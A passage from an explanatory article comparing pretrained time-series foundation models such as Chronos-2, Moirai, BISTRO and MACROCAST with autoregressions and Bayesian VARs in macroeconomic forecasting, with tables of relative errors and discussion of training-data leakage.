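| Small neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.91 |
| Regression trees | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.011 | 1.023 | 1.42 |
| Moirai | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.48 |
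| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.09 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.10 |

Most of the gains were between 1% and 5%, and a year ahead almost no model beat the autoregression by a useful margin. Chronos-2, the newest model in the table, was the most accurate at every horizon. Some older pretrained models occasionally produced absurd forecasts. Lag-Llama, which is not in the table, had an error seven times the autoregression's on one series. The small neural network did especially badly on series close to a unit root, with errors more than 50% above the benchmark's on several of them.

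The models' accuracy also varied by type of variable. One month ahead, all of them beat the autoregression on the median labour-market series, but most lost to it on interest and exchange rates at every horizon. For housing, TimesFM cut the median error by 45% a year ahead, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007–09. The test cannot show whether that prediction reflects forecasting skill or leakage from its training data.

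The listed training data for three of the pretrained models, including Moirai, include many of the 120 series. Carriero and colleagues could not retrain these models, so they gave the econometric models a similar advantage by estimating them on data up to the end of 2022. The Bayesian VAR and the factor model then improved dramatically and clearly beat the pretrained models they had previously only matched. The result shows how much hindsight can improve forecasts, but it probably overstates how much the pretrained models gained, because a VAR fitted to just these 120 series learns more from them than a network trained on them along with billions of other observations.

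They also used a pretrained model to forecast the Bayesian VAR's errors and added the result to the VAR's forecast. If the VAR forecasts growth of 2% and the pretrained model predicts that this is 0.3 points too low, the combined forecast is 2.3%. This is a learned version of intercept correction. With Moirai, the median error ratio one month ahead was 0.973, better than either model alone, and the worst ratio fell from 1.44 to 1.14. The gain disappeared a year ahead. The VAR and the pretrained models did well on different series one month ahead, but by six months they did poorly on the same ones. Any leakage in the pretrained model also affects the combined forecast.

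A similar test favoured Chronos-2 more strongly. According to the *MACROCAST* paper, Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026) found that the model beat Bayesian VARs of several sizes on average, most clearly during crises. Fine-tuning it (training it further) on a short sample of US data made it worse. That test did not rule out leakage either, and leaked outcomes would help most in a crisis, because nothing in the earlier data predicts it.

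Some of the benefit comes from using several series together. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports a test on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. The model was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing when it forecast each component from its own past. When it forecast the components jointly, it beat exponential smoothing in most comparisons, both three and twelve months ahead.

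### A central bankers' model and a test in New Zealand

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) built BISTRO by fine-tuning Moirai on 4,925 economic series from 63 economies. Koyuncu and colleagues tested it on data from 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onward. The table gives RMSEs relative to a one-lag autoregression, averaged across countries. The horizons are 1, 3, 6 and 12 months for inflation and unemployment, and one to four quarters for output.

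| Variable | Model | Shortest horizon | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | BISTRO | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Inflation | Moirai | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| Unemployment | BISTRO | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Unemployment | Moirai | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.57 |
| Output | BISTRO | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| Output | Moirai | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 2.12 |

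A few countries distort the averages. For example, Moirai's error in forecasting Italian inflation a year ahead was nine times the autoregression's. Some figures in the paper's text also do not match its tables, such as 0.85 instead of 1.03 for BISTRO's inflation forecasts a year ahead. BISTRO clearly forecast unemployment and output well up to about three quarters ahead, and fine-tuning clearly helped.

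The benchmark was also weak for inflation. The series was the annual rate, which covers price changes over the past twelve months, so a jump in prices drops out of the rate exactly a year later. A model with only one lag cannot predict that.

Koyuncu and colleagues removed the test years from the training data but kept all the others from 1984 to 2024, so the model that forecast 1995 had learned from the next three decades. They also did not account for data revisions because, they argue, most series other than gross domestic product (GDP) are revised little. *BISTRO* (2026), a shorter BIS article, highlights the inflation surge of 2021, which was in the training sample. The model forecast that the surge would last, while the autoregression forecast a quick return to normal. The article argues that a model that had memorised the series would have reproduced the surge perfectly. But a model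 can benefit from training on an episode without memorising it. It may have learned that a jump of this shape tends to last.

BISTRO also makes conditional forecasts, and it reproduced one real nonlinearity that a linear model would miss. A 3% fall in oil prices lowered its inflation forecast by less than a 3% rise increased it. Although BISTRO was trained on billions of observations, it shares a weakness with small regressions. The shorter article warns that assuming higher interest rates makes the model forecast higher inflation, because the two have moved together in the past.

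Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, reported much larger gains for New Zealand when forecasting annual growth one quarter ahead from 1999 to 2024. For national GDP, the no-change forecast missed by 1.44 points on average, and a mid-sized version of Moirai missed by 0.48. For farming and other primary industries, the RMSE was 4.12 for the no-change forecast, 3.23 for ARIMA and 1.27 for the largest Moirai.

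Gains of this size are hard to believe. In the goods-producing industries between 2020 and 2022, ARIMA had an RMSE of 10.98 and the mid-sized Moirai 3.78, although no one could have predicted a lockdown from the earlier figures. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the series may have been in the training data, which is a likelier explanation than skill. They also compared Moirai with two models that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand uses. Moirai's RMSE for quarterly growth from 2009 to 2019 was 0.27, against 0.49 and 0.63 for the bank's models. They concluded that the three were about equally accurate, but their significance tests compared models only with ARIMA, not Moirai with the bank's models.

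### A test without leakage

Carriero and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of leakage with MACROCAST, a network with about one million coefficients, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. They trained it in two stages.

1. They trained it on about ten million artificial series, with trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and switches between regimes. No real data entered this stage.
2. For each month of the test, they took the data as published at that date and estimated a factor model, Bayesian VARs and autoregressions on them. They simulated new data from these models, added panels made by reshuffling blocks of the published figures, and fine-tuned the network on the result. This took nine minutes a month.

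Chib and Tan (2025) had already used simulated data in a similar way in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, training a network partly on millions of artificial histories generated from an economic theory of households and firms.

The MACROCAST test covered 123 US series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out the first half of 2020. Every model received only the data available at each date, and forecasts were scored against figures published about six months after the month they cover. The table gives RMSEs relative to a one-lag autoregression.

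| Variable | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all series | Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Median of all series | Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Median of all series | MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Payroll employment | Bayesian VAR | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 1.042 |
| Payroll employment | Chronos-2 | 0.849 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.963 |
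| Payroll employment | MACROCAST | 0.747 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.900 |
| Industrial production | Bayesian VAR | 0.962 | 1.028 | 1.054 | 1.040 |
| Industrial production | Chronos-2 | 1.011 | 1.009 | 1.015 | 1.017 |
| Industrial production | MACROCAST | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 1.002 |
| Unemployment | Bayesian VAR | 0.814 | 0.969 | 1.002 | 1.046 |
| Unemployment | Chronos-2 | 0.811 | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.991 |
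| Unemployment | MACROCAST | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 1.001 |
| Federal funds rate | Bayesian VAR | 1.557 | 1.258 | 1.098 | 1.126 |
| Federal funds rate | Chronos-2 | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 1.009 |
| Federal funds rate | MACROCAST | 0.863 | 0.893 | 0.952 | 0.989 |

The results for MACROCAST and the Bayesian VAR are free of both kinds of leakage. Chronos-2 also received only the data published by each date, but its training set may still have included the outcomes. Its lead over the autoregression one month ahead was 2.3% in this test, compared with 5.5% in the 1985–2019 test. The two tests cover different periods, so the drop does not measure how much leakage had helped it.

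MACROCAST beat the autoregression on 86% of series one month ahead and on about 75% a year ahead, though usually by very little. Employment was the exception, with gains of 25% one month ahead and 10% a year ahead. Chronos-2 was much better on housing, where it cut the median error a year ahead by 24%, compared with 8% for MACROCAST, but Carriero and colleagues thought Chronos-2's wider training data might have helped it there.

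The Bayesian VAR's poor record on interest rates is weak evidence about the method, because the researchers estimated it on differenced data, whereas forecasters in Litterman's tradition use levels and a prior centred on a unit root.

MACROCAST's gains were largest around the recession of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008–09. The autoregression was hard to beat in the calm years of the mid-2000s and 2016–19, and it forecast the federal funds rate better than MACROCAST while the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily in 2022 and 2023. Carriero and colleagues see the gains in turbulent periods as a sign that the network captures nonlinear behaviour. A simpler possibility is that the network does something close to averaging linear forecasts, a method that improved accuracy long before neural networks. Most of the second training stage used data simulated from linear models, and the best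 forecast of such data is linear too. A network trained on several kinds of linear model learns to identify which kind a series resembles and to forecast accordingly. The test did not include a plain average of the forecasts from the Bayesian VAR, the factor model and the autoregression, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.
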